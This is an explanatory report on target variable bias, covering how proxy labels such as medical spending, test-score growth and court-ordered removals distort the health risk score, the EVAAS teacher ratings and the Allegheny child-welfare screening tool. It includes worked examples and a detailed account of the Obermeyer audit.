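# Target variable bias in deployed predictive models: teacher dismissals, access to medical care and child-welfare screening

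## The three systems and what each was built to predict

A predictive model learns from past cases whose outcomes were recorded. To predict loan defaults, a bank's analysts collect old loans, each marked as repaid or not, and a program searches the borrowers' details for patterns that separate the two groups. But databases rarely record the things an institution most wants to know, such as how ill a patient will be next year or whether a child is in danger at home. They contain records such as insurance bills and court orders instead. Developers therefore choose a recorded outcome that seems close enough, and the model learns to predict that.

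The *target of interest*, written Y*, is what the decision-maker wants to know, and often nobody can observe it directly. The *proxy label*, written Y, is the recorded outcome that stands in for it. *Target variable bias* is any systematic difference between the two. Random errors, such as clerks' slips when entering sums of money, tend to cancel out over thousands of cases, so a model could still be right on average. A systematic difference remains however many cases the developers add.

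Arrest records show how such a gap can arise. American courts use risk scores to judge whether a defendant will offend again. Developers train these scores on rearrest because nobody observes offending directly. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while police arrest Black Americans for drug offences at more than twice the rate of white Americans. Even a model that predicted rearrest perfectly would therefore misrepresent who goes on to commit drug offences.

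The usual way of testing a model does not reveal the problem. Analysts run the model on past cases held back from training and compare its predictions with the records, which shows only how well it predicts Y. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that good results on such a test cannot establish that the predictions are valid for Y*. For that, the paper turns to the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they cannot see. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) contrasts height with socioeconomic status. A tape measure gives a person's height fairly accurately, but researchers have to infer socioeconomic status from income, wealth, education or occupation, and each choice brings an assumption with it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure.

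### The health risk score

Many American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex illness a dedicated nursing team and easier access to primary care appointments. The programmes are too expensive to offer to everyone, so most large health systems and insurers rely on commercial software to identify candidates. By industry estimates, such software scores roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

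*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used of these tools at a large academic hospital. The software predicted a patient's total medical spending in the current year from the previous year's insurance claims data: age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients whose predicted spending was above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctor, who saw some background on the patient and considered whether the programme would help.

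The hospital wanted to know which patients would benefit most from the programme. This is a causal question, because it compares how a patient would fare with and without the programme, and it cannot be answered directly from past records. Two substitutions made the problem manageable. Health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, so they used sickness in place of benefit. The developers then measured sickness by spending.

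Sicker people generally receive more care and have higher medical costs. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice to predict costs reasonable because the programme was partly meant to save money. They also note that when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged accuracy by how well each one predicted costs. But costs reflect only the care that patients receive. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, two patients with the same needs and different access to care will have different costs.

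### Value-added scores

A value-added score estimates how much a teacher contributed to the growth in pupils' test results. In 2011 the Houston Independent School District, which had more than 215,000 pupils, licensed EVAAS, a system that produces these scores, from the software company SAS. EVAAS compares a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for their grade or course, according to Courthouse News, which covered a lawsuit that Houston teachers later brought. The district used the scores to judge its teachers' performance, and according to the case record it soon announced a goal of dismissing most of those it rated ineffective.

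SAS kept the working algorithm secret, but its documentation describes the general form. Jacobs and Wallach set out the version meant for subjects that pupils sit tests in year after year. It treats a pupil's score as a sum:

test score = average for that subject, grade and year + effects of the pupil's current and earlier teachers + random error

Where several teachers shared a class, the model weights each one's effect by their share of the teaching time. Suppose the average score is 60 points and last year's teacher has an estimated effect of +2. If a pupil scores 65, the remaining 3 points are divided between this year's teacher and chance. The model makes this calculation for all of a teacher's pupils together. Each teacher's estimate starts at the average and moves away from it only as evidence accumulates, so a teacher with few results gets an estimate close to the average.

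The inputs are test scores and a record of who taught whom. In this version of the model, teachers are the only influence on a pupil's result with a term of their own. There is no term for the family, the school or a bad year. Houston's stated aim was "having an effective teacher in every HISD classroom". The target of interest was effectiveness, and Houston used growth in test scores as a proxy for it.

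### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The third system is used at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator ("screen in") or close the report, unless it alleges physical or sexual abuse, which the county must investigate (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The county has discretion over what Pennsylvania calls general protective service referrals, which concern a risk of harm and include many reports of neglect. These made up 79 percent of referrals in 2017 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2019).

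The county already had a database that joins child-welfare records to those of other public services. It held a lot of information about the families in these reports, but staff had little time to read it. When the county reviewed cases that had ended in critical incidents, it found many in which screeners had closed one call after another about the same child. Each decision was defensible by itself, but the full history showed that the county should have stepped in.

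The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) was the response, and the county has used it since August 2016. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) describes it from the developers' side. The researchers had more than 800 variables on the people named in each referral, covering earlier referrals and placements, welfare, the county jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health. The tool's first version used 71 of them. It did not use the allegation itself, which was left to the screener to assess. The screener entered ratings of risk and safety before seeing a score from 1 to 20. If the score was 18 or above, the software marked the report for investigation, though a supervisor could overrule it.

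The score reflects the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, on the condition that the county investigates the report. Among children whose reports the county did investigate between April 2010 and May 2016, 13 percent went into a placement outside the home within that time. (The first version also displayed a second score, for the chance of a new report if the county closed this one, which the county's leaders never accepted.)

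Chouldechova and colleagues give two reasons for choosing removal as the outcome to predict. First, removals can be looked up, and they consider removal a good proxy for severe maltreatment. Second, hotline workers do not control whether a child is removed. If the developers had trained the tool to predict a decision that those workers make, a high score might have led the workers to make that decision, which would then have made the score look accurate.

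Removal is an action by the authorities, whereas the hotline worker wants to know what may happen to the child. Official descriptions sometimes blur this distinction. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a public page by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, presents the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Harm is the target of interest, but the label is removal, which misses harm that never comes before a judge and depends on how investigators and courts behave. Erin Dalton, a deputy director of the department, was plainer with the Associated Press (2017), saying that there was no perfect predictor and that the researchers had built the best model the county's data allowed for new reports and removals.

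### Forecasts and estimates

The health score and the AFST both forecast an event in a particular person's life. Analysts can check the health score after a year against the patient's medical bills, and the AFST after two years against court records of whether a judge removed the child, at least for families the county investigated. They can therefore judge a forecast's accuracy separately from the choice of event, and may find that the forecast was accurate but the event was a poor stand-in for what mattered.

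A value-added score estimates the effect a teacher has already had on test results, and a school district then uses that estimate as a measure of the teacher's quality. The score does not forecast a later event that could confirm it. Nobody records a teacher's effect directly, so the proxy is itself the product of a statistical model. The score may include growth that the teacher did not cause, or it may be an accurate estimate of the teacher's effect on test scores, but test scores may capture little of what makes teaching good. Researchers have to test the score indirectly, for example by checking whether a teacher's scores are similar from year to year.

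### Where the grouping comes from

The developers of the AFST were among the first to use the phrase "target variable bias", which they applied to their own tool. In the 2018 paper, Chouldechova and colleagues considered which concerns would remain if a model predicted removal perfectly. One was that removal is only a proxy for severe maltreatment or neglect. They wrote that if hotline callers, screeners and investigators treat racial groups differently, removal may be a better proxy for some groups than for others. Two years later, Fogliato and colleagues, including Chouldechova, defined the phrase formally and rather narrowly as a gap between the true and recorded outcomes that differs by race.

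Guerdan and colleagues credit both papers and widen the term to cover five statistical problems, from measurement error to confounding, whether or not race is involved. Only this broad sense fits all three systems, since the teachers' complaint about value-added scores does not depend on race. Obermeyer and colleagues had used *label choice bias* for the part of the problem that comes from picking one available proxy over another. Jacobs and Wallach had also discussed teacher scores and care management together, as two failures of measurement.

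Guerdan and colleagues named the three cases together as harms of target variable bias in one sentence of their introduction. Models with this bias, they write, have "contributed to unwarranted firing of teachers", helped to keep patients' access to care unequal, and worried the social workers who look into reports of abuse and neglect. The third claim is weaker than the first two because it is about social workers' concerns, not harm to children or families.

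The claim about teachers is the strongest of the three and has the weakest citation. Guerdan and colleagues cite *Productivity and Selection of Human Capital with Machine Learning* (Chalfin, Danieli and colleagues, 2016), which reports a simulation in which no teacher lost a job. Chalfin and colleagues used records from 2009 and 2010 to predict the 2011 value-added scores of 664 mathematics teachers and 707 English teachers, then calculated how much pupils would gain if schools replaced the lowest-ranked tenth with average teachers. Averaged over all pupils, the gain was 0.0167 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.0111 in English, which Chalfin and colleagues count in favour of the method.

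They do warn of omitted payoff bias, which arises when an organisation has several goals and an algorithm predicts only one. They think this is no obstacle for teachers if one accepts test scores as the measure that matters most, or believes that teaching to the tested material also fosters skills such as critical thinking. Critics of value-added scores dispute those assumptions. The evidence that districts actually dismissed teachers over such scores comes from court and personnel records.

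The three cases also differ in the kind of evidence available. Obermeyer and colleagues had the health score's inputs, predictions and label, as well as the patients' medical records, so they could audit the tool and train new models on other labels to see what changed. The evidence on value-added scores consists largely of statistical tests, some of which use random assignment of teachers to classes, and records made public through lawsuits.

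Researchers have studied the AFST with a wider range of methods than the other two systems, including the developers' own validation, outside audits, interviews with hotline workers, and comparisons of decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University led one such evaluation for the county. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) conducted another using a difference-in-differences design, which compares one group's change over time with that of a comparison group. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan had helped build the tool.

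## How the wrong prediction target distorts a model

Imagine a developer with unlimited data who trains the best possible model. For a person with recorded characteristics X, that model outputs E[Y|X], the average value of the proxy label among everyone with those characteristics. The average has two parts:

E[Y|X] = E[Y*|X] + E[Y − Y*|X]

The first part is the average of the target of interest, and the second is the average gap between the record and the target for people of that description. The equation only rearranges terms, and it assumes that Y and Y* are on the same scale. But it shows why better modelling does not help, since a model reproduces the gap more accurately as it gets closer to E[Y|X].

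How much harm this does depends on how the gap varies from person to person. If every patient's bills leave out the same $500, the model's predictions are all $500 too low, but the patients stay in the same order, so a programme that takes the top 3 percent still enrols the right people. The order also stays the same if everyone's bills come to 80 percent of what their illness warrants, even though the gap is larger for sicker patients. The order can change when people with the same needs have different gaps.

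### A worked example

Take two groups of 100 people. In each group, 25 people have two chronic conditions, 25 have three, 25 have four and 25 have five, and the number of conditions is what a care programme cares about. The health system spends $1,000 per condition on people in group A and $800 on people in group B, who perhaps live further from a clinic. (The audit of the health risk score found a gap of this kind between White and Black patients.)

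| Conditions | People in each group | Spending per person, group A | Spending per person, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | $2,000 | $1,600 |
| 3 | 25 | $3,000 | $2,400 |
| 4 | 25 | $4,000 | $3,200 |
| 5 | 25 | $5,000 | $4,000 |

Now suppose a model predicts everyone's spending to the dollar, and the programme admits anyone at $4,000 or more. It takes 50 people from group A and 25 from group B, because people with four conditions reach the cutoff in group A but not in group B. If the programme filled the same 75 places by need, it would first take the 50 people with five conditions, then draw lots for the last 25 places among the 50 people with four. Each group could then expect 37 or 38 places.

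If we price need in the equation at $1,000 per condition, the gap is zero for everyone in group A. In group B, it ranges from −$400 for the healthiest people to −$1,000 for the sickest. The model makes no prediction errors, so the gap causes all of the unequal result.

This model would pass a common fairness check called calibration, which requires that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. Everyone with a score of $4,000 goes on to cost $4,000, so the score is calibrated on spending. But it is miscalibrated on need, because people with that score have four conditions if they are in group A and five if they are in group B. An analyst who had only the bills would not detect this difference.

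Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, produced the same pattern in simulated data, where they knew the true outcome. They generated 10,000 cases with one true outcome and several proxy labels, one of which depended partly on group membership. A model trained on that label was calibrated across the two groups when they checked it against the label, but not when they checked it against the true outcome.

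Adjusting the model until it looks fair on the label does not help either. In *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes* (2021), Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues applied a standard fairness correction to predictions of health spending and found that racial differences remained in other measures of health.

### Three patterns of error

Guerdan and colleagues classify label errors by what they depend on. Uniform error is random noise unrelated to the person or the outcome. At worst it shifts every prediction by the same amount, so a model can still learn to rank people correctly.

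Class-dependent error affects records of yes-or-no outcomes. The records miss some real cases and include some false ones, at two different rates, but each rate is the same for everybody. Suppose a county's files identify 80 percent of maltreated children and wrongly list 10 percent of the others. The rate in the files is then 0.10 + 0.70 × the true rate. Children with a true risk of 50 percent appear to have a risk of 45 percent, and children with a true risk of 10 percent appear to have a risk of 17 percent. Ranking children by apparent risk still puts them in the right order, but the wrong percentages matter if someone acts on them. A rule to investigate every child with an apparent risk above 20 percent would include children whose true risk is just over 14 percent.

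With feature-dependent error, the error rates differ between kinds of people. It is called group-dependent error when the characteristic is legally protected, such as race. Suppose the files include 90 percent of real cases in one community and 60 percent in another, with no false entries. A true risk of 30 percent in the first community then shows up as 27 percent and a true risk of 40 percent in the second as 24 percent, so the child in greater danger gets the lower score. The worked example has this kind of error, and the AFST would too if callers and investigators treat racial groups differently, as its developers feared.

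A model can learn an error that differs by group even when group membership is not an input, because other inputs may reveal it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tests this by adding increasing amounts of bias to the labels in several datasets. Unfairness between groups grew faster in the datasets whose inputs were strongly tied to group membership. In two datasets where the tie was weak, even the largest amount of label bias made no significant difference. Leaving race out of the health score therefore did not ensure that it was free of such an error, since its inputs included detailed past costs, which may reveal race.

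### Five sources of the gap

Guerdan and colleagues also trace the source of the errors behind these patterns, using a causal diagram, in which arrows show which things influence which. People made past decisions using the recorded facts about a case (X) and often other information that never reached a database. The target of interest (Y*) gives rise to the proxy label (Y). In many settings, the decision also changed what happened next, which adds another arrow. For example, enrolling a patient in a care programme can improve the patient's health and also raise the bills.

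Of their five sources, only outcome measurement error can occur without this last arrow. It arises whenever the label records something other than the target, as when a company trains a hiring model on managers' reviews because it has no direct measure of how well people work.

The other four arise from past decisions. Intervention effects are changes that those decisions caused in the outcome. For example, a school gives a struggling pupil a tutor and the pupil passes, so the model learns that such pupils are unlikely to fail. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models trained on such records systematically underestimate risk for the high-risk people who would respond best to help.

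Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for people who received a particular decision. A court learns whether a defendant would be rearrested on bail only if a judge granted bail. Selection bias arises when those people are not representative of everyone considered for the decision. If judges refused bail to one group more often than to others, the rearrest records contain few of its members, and a model is likely to predict less well for them.

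Confounding occurs when a factor missing from the database influences both the decision and the outcome. A hotline worker might hear about a violent new partner during the call and send an investigator, and the same fact might later persuade a judge to remove the child. An analyst with only the database cannot tell how much the investigation contributed to the removal and how much the danger did. The usual statistical corrections assume that the analyst has data on every confounding factor, so the effects of past decisions are hard to correct for.

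Testing a model on held-back records reveals none of the five problems, because those records came from the same process as the training records. The tutored pupil's pass counts as a pass in both sets. Neither set includes outcomes for defendants who stayed in jail or information about the violent partner. The model's predictions can therefore match the test records even where both are wrong.

Guerdan and colleagues therefore treat model-building as two steps. In the first, developers decide how the recorded data relate to Y*. In the second, they train a model to predict whatever the first step produced. Testing the model on held-back records checks only the second step. The first step rests on assumptions, which developers often do not state. Several published methods that the paper reviews assume that the label and the target are the same.

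Laboratory research on how people use predictions usually overlooks the same problem. Of the 72 experiments in the review, 66 assumed that the label was the target, that people and the model had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) consider bias from mismeasured labels harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias.

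### When more information makes a model worse

Model builders often use all the data they have because they expect an uninformative feature to do no harm and an informative one to improve the predictions. This reasoning is sound when the label is right, but the worked example shows how it can fail when the label is biased.

A model given only the number of conditions cannot distinguish the two groups, so it predicts $900 per condition for everyone. Its spending prediction is wrong for every person, by between $200 and $500, but it ranks people exactly by need, and the 75 places split evenly. If the model is also given group membership, or last year's spending, which reveals group membership, it predicts spending perfectly and the split goes back to 50 and 25. With need priced at $1,000 per condition as before, the model's average squared error in predicting need doubles.

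Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when this happens in general. They compare a short model with a fuller one that has an extra feature, both trained on the proxy label, and measure the average squared error of each against the target. In simplified notation, their result is:

error of fuller model − error of short model = G − 2C

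G is the amount by which the extra feature reduces the error in predicting the proxy label, and is never negative. C is the covariance between the fuller model's predictions and the target among people who are alike on all the other features, averaged over the population. Covariance is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The fuller model predicts the target better only if C is more than half of G. If C is zero or negative, adding any feature that changes the predictions makes them less accurate for the target.

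For a single feature that enters the model as a simple multiple, the condition becomes a rule about signs. The developer should leave the feature out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is unrelated to the target or relates to the label and the target in opposite directions. The old advice still holds when the label differs from the target only by independent noise. In a supplement, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra features do not hurt in this case and generally help.

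A model meant to predict offending can go wrong if it is trained to predict arrests. For example, two people may have the same number of past arrests even though police patrol one person's neighbourhood much more heavily. If neighbourhood has little to do with whether people offend, the person in the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. That person is therefore less likely to offend in future, but more likely to be arrested. A model that is trained on arrests and uses neighbourhood as an input will raise this person's risk score when it should lower it.

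In their simulation, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues put every variable on a common scale. They set the effect of policing on arrest, the effect of behaviour on arrest, and the link between past and future behaviour to 0.4 each. The equations in their supplement imply that, if neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, its covariance among people with equal arrest records is about +0.31 with future arrests and about −0.06 with future offending.

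They also tried the idea on 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. They had data on rearrests but not on actual offending, so they simulated offending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out location improved predictions of offending if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, but worsened them if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Nobody can tell from the county's data which assumption is correct. This is the main limit on the result, because applying the rule requires knowing how a feature relates to an outcome that nobody has recorded. Developers need another source for that relationship, such as a survey or a well-founded theory of how police choose whom to arrest.

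Health care offers a better test because the records include a measure of illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the synthetic version of the hospital's data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They trained two models to predict spending, one with all 150 available predictors and one with 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic illnesses the following year. At every programme size they tried, the model with fewer predictors found more of these patients and enrolled more Black patients. The comparison does not show which of the omitted features made the larger model worse. Counts of chronic illness also depend on diagnosis, so they may miss some illness among people who rarely see a doctor.

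Mhasawade and colleagues used the same synthetic data to isolate the effect of including race in a model. They first trained a model to predict spending without using race. At a given score, White patients cost more and Black patients had more chronic conditions. An analyst who trusted the spending figures might conclude that the model was underestimating White patients and add race to correct it. Adding race evened out spending at the score where the hospital began to consider patients for the programme, but it widened the difference in chronic conditions. Adding race can be the right correction when the label is sound, so an analyst needs to know whether it is before deciding.

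*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) reports a similar reversal. The models with the fullest inputs had the smallest errors on the proxy label, but a model that used only features based on an interpretable rubric had the smallest errors on the true outcome.

### Targets that no record can contain

In the examples so far, a better record could in principle capture the target. A thorough medical examination, for instance, would show how many conditions a patient has. But in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) argues that decision-makers usually want to know a counterfactual outcome, which is what would happen to a person under conditions that may never occur. Tal calls the mismatch between such a target and the recorded outcome *target specification bias*.

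The standard example comes from Pittsburgh in the mid-1990s. A team that included Rich Caruana trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. A neural network did well. When it compared a patient who died with one who survived, it gave the higher risk to the patient who died in 86 percent of cases. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced a rule that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

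In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, and the researchers learned why by talking to physicians. Doctors considered pneumonia especially dangerous for people with asthma and often sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate. If a hospital had used the model to allocate beds, it would have given these patients low priority and taken away the care that was keeping them alive.

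The doctors needed to know who would be likely to die if every patient received the same care, but the records showed who died under the care each patient actually got. Guerdan and colleagues call this an intervention effect. The deaths were counted correctly, and death was not a crude substitute for something else, as spending is for sickness. More careful record-keeping would not remove the problem. Tal notes that it tends to become more pronounced as the data improve, because the benefit of intensive care is real and good data show it clearly.

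Diagnostic models can have the same problem. A developer might train a skin cancer model on biopsy results, which are highly reliable. But Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so the biopsy records may contain few of their early cancers. A doctor deciding whether to refer a patient wants to know what a prompt, accurate test would find, regardless of how likely that patient would ordinarily be to get one.

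The pneumonia model's forecast matched the real world, but it holds only as long as care stays the same. That is enough for an insurer estimating next year's deaths under existing care, but not for a hospital that will use the forecast to change the care. Tal rejects the general claim that a machine-learning model is only meant to match the real world, arguing that this confuses the label with the target, since even perfect labels are only stand-ins for what the user wants to know.

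Tal looks for a remedy in metrology, the science of measurement. Physicists define the second as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from an undisturbed caesium atom. No laboratory has an undisturbed atom, so physicists work out how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal conditions and include the remaining doubt in its stated uncertainty. Tal wants developers to report a model's accuracy in the same way, relative to the target as its users define it. This would be hard to do in medicine. Physicists have a well-tested theory of what disturbs a caesium atom and can vary the conditions to check it, but hospitals know much less about how a given patient would have fared under different treatment. Hospitals also have to choose which alternative they mean, since the risk without treatment differs from the risk under standard care.

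The problem also arises outside medicine. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe that organisations mostly judge such models by how well they predict, and that no one is accountable for whether people end up better off. One of their examples is Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which identifies pupils at risk of leaving school but not which of them would stay if the school offered help. An observational study suggested that the system had little or no effect on how pupils did.

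All three systems described earlier have a counterfactual target. The hospital needs to know who would benefit from the care programme. According to Guerdan and colleagues, the developers of the AFST meant it to assess a child's "latent risk" of maltreatment before the county steps in, whereas a removal comes after an investigation. A value-added score compares pupils' actual results with those they would have had under an average teacher, which nobody can observe.

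## An audit of the health care risk score from the inside

Companies that sell risk scores rarely let outsiders examine them, so researchers usually have to guess how a score works from its results. Obermeyer and colleagues were able to examine the health score because Obermeyer was at a health system that had bought the software and let the team use it and the data free of charge, according to Massive Science's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?* The team had no contact with the manufacturer until after finishing the analysis.

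The researchers studied primary care patients at the hospital from 2013 to 2015, all of them under contracts that made the hospital share the financial risk of their care. The main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Many appeared in more than one year, so counting each patient once per calendar year gave 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. All the patients had insurance, 71 percent through commercial insurers and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. Patients had reported their own race. The researchers classified anyone who identified as Black as Black, and classified patients as White only if they reported no other race or ethnicity.

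The team checked the score's calibration by comparing Black and White patients who had the same score, first on their health over the forecast year and then on their costs. They paid most attention to the 97th percentile, the hospital's cutoff for automatic identification.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients were also sicker than White patients at other levels of the score.

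The team then compared test results, which show how severe an illness is. At the same risk score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues used clinical trials and long-term studies of other patients, rather than deaths at the hospital, to estimate that gaps of this size correspond to differences in death rates of 7.6 percent for blood pressure and 30 percent for diabetes.

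The care programme could have distorted the comparison. If it made high-scoring patients healthier within the year, their test results would understate how ill they would have been without it. The team ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

The score looked fair when judged by costs. Black patients with a median score had costs of $5,147 for the year, compared with $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. If anything, the score slightly underestimated Black patients' costs relative to White patients'.

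### Why equal illness led to unequal bills

Care for Black patients in the sample cost an average of 12 percent more than care for White patients, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. But Black patients were also much sicker, with 58 percent more active conditions (1.9 compared with 1.2). Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients.

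A simple count of illnesses gives arthritis the same weight as heart failure, so some of that gap could reflect a different mix of illnesses. When the team compared patients with the same specific conditions, the gap fell to $1,144, so the mix explains a little over a third of it. The two groups also received different kinds of care. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

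The audit measured this gap but did not test what caused it. Obermeyer and colleagues rely on earlier research to explain it, beginning with poverty. Poorer patients who have insurance may still live far from a clinic, lack transport, or be unable to leave a job or a child for an appointment. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination or a strained relationship between doctor and patient. Studies have found that Black patients trust the health system less, and that doctors perceive Black patients' intelligence and pain tolerance differently. The team considers the strongest evidence to be a trial in Oakland that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients who saw a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care they were offered.

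Unequal spending may not fully explain why Black patients were sicker at the same score. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, then grouped patients whose records indicated similar levels of illness. The average prediction, 1.35 conditions, nearly matched the observed average of 1.36. But predictions were 0.78 conditions too low for a group with hypertension and many earlier conditions, about a third of the sample, and too high for the four healthier groups.

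The score was too low for both Black and White patients in the hypertension group, but that group included 49 percent of Black patient-years and only 33 percent of White patient-years. Part of the racial gap therefore arises because the score tracks illness loosely and Black patients are more often very ill. Some of the gap could persist even if the health system spent the same on equally sick patients.

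Even among similar patients, those in the hypertension group, the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. The difference across the whole sample was 0.65. A rough calculation from the published figures attributes about 0.2 of that to the larger share of Black patients in the hypertension group and the rest to differences within groups. Modenesi and colleagues caution that their results describe the synthetic records, not the hospital's actual patients.

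### The rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent

The audit's best-known claim is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The 46.5 percent figure comes from a simulation, not a retrained model.

Obermeyer and colleagues started with everyone above the 97th percentile, of whom 17.7 percent were Black. They compared the number of chronic conditions of a White patient above the cutoff and a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more. They repeated this until the next two patients in line to swap were equally sick. By then 46.5 percent of the group was Black.

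The top 3 percent of this sample is about 3,000 patient-years, so the number of Black patient-years among them would rise from roughly 530 to 1,400. Black patients made up 11.9 percent of the sample, so the original score already selected them at a higher rate than White patients. The simulation suggests that it should have selected them far more often, given how ill they were.

This result would be hard for a working model to match, because the swaps use the conditions patients had in the year the score was meant to forecast, which a model would have to predict. When the team trained a model to predict chronic conditions, 26.7 percent of its highest-risk group was Black.

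The paper's abstract also describes the rise as a change in who receives "additional help", but the simulation covers only the 3 percent of patients whom the hospital identified automatically. Only 1.3 percent of patient-years ended in enrolment.

News coverage sometimes applied the figure of 200 million people to this one product, though it refers to the whole class of commercial tools. Wired's *A Health Care Algorithm Offered Less Care to Black Patients* (2019) gives a figure of 70 million patients for the audited software, which Obermeyer had mentioned in a talk.

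### The vendor's reply and the doctors' decisions

The audit did not name the software, but journalists identified it as Impact Pro, a product of Optum, which belongs to the insurance group UnitedHealth. When Wired asked whether the study had examined its software, Optum replied that doctors should not rely on such scores alone to make decisions about patients. In a fuller statement, which Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, Optum welcomed the confirmation that its model predicted costs well, but called the researchers' conclusions and the hospital's use of the model "misleading". The company said that the cost model was one of many pieces of information for choosing patients, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of each patient's needs.

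In a later email, a spokesperson blamed "one health system's incorrect use" of a tool meant for forecasting costs. Obermeyer agreed that the model was not racially biased as a predictor of cost. But he told the same reporter that although everyone knew it predicted cost, "everyone was very obviously using it to predict risk". He said developers, hospitals, insurers and researchers had all made the same mistake (both replies appear in Massive Science).

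Cynthia Burghard, an analyst at the research firm IDC, also asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. She said in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* that good practice often means combining several kinds of information. New York's insurance and health regulators put the responsibility on UnitedHealth. In a letter of 25 October 2019, quoted in Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, they told the company to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it.

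Optum's reply implied that doctors' judgement should correct the score, and the audit offers some evidence on whether it did. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who joined the programme. To see what would have happened without doctors' judgement, Obermeyer and colleagues picked patients at random within each percentile of the score, keeping that percentile's actual enrolment rate. The resulting group was 18.3 percent Black.

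With about 1,300 patient-years in the programme, the difference is about a dozen enrolments. The paper reports a P value of 0.83, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 83 percent of the time. Its summary of the sample gives the Black share of the programme as 18.2 percent, which would mean no improvement. Obermeyer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, which their own test does not establish. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted conditions at each percentile would have raised the Black share to 26.9 percent.

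Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so the figures do not measure doctors' judgement alone. For example, eligibility varied with the practice a patient attended, and patients in nursing homes did not qualify. Still, the figures do not support the idea that doctors at this hospital made up for the score's errors.

### Whether diagnoses and test results measure need

The audit's main comparison assumes that a count of chronic conditions measures need better than spending does. But a condition enters the count only after someone diagnoses it, and barriers to care that reduce spending can also prevent diagnosis. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.3 a year against 4.9, although they were sicker.

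*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that uses a patient's age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed them with diabetes. Compared with a fuller measure that also counted people whose blood tests showed diabetes, the model underestimated the risk in every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If the hospital's records undercount illness in the same way, the true gap between Black and White patients at the 97th percentile is larger than one condition.

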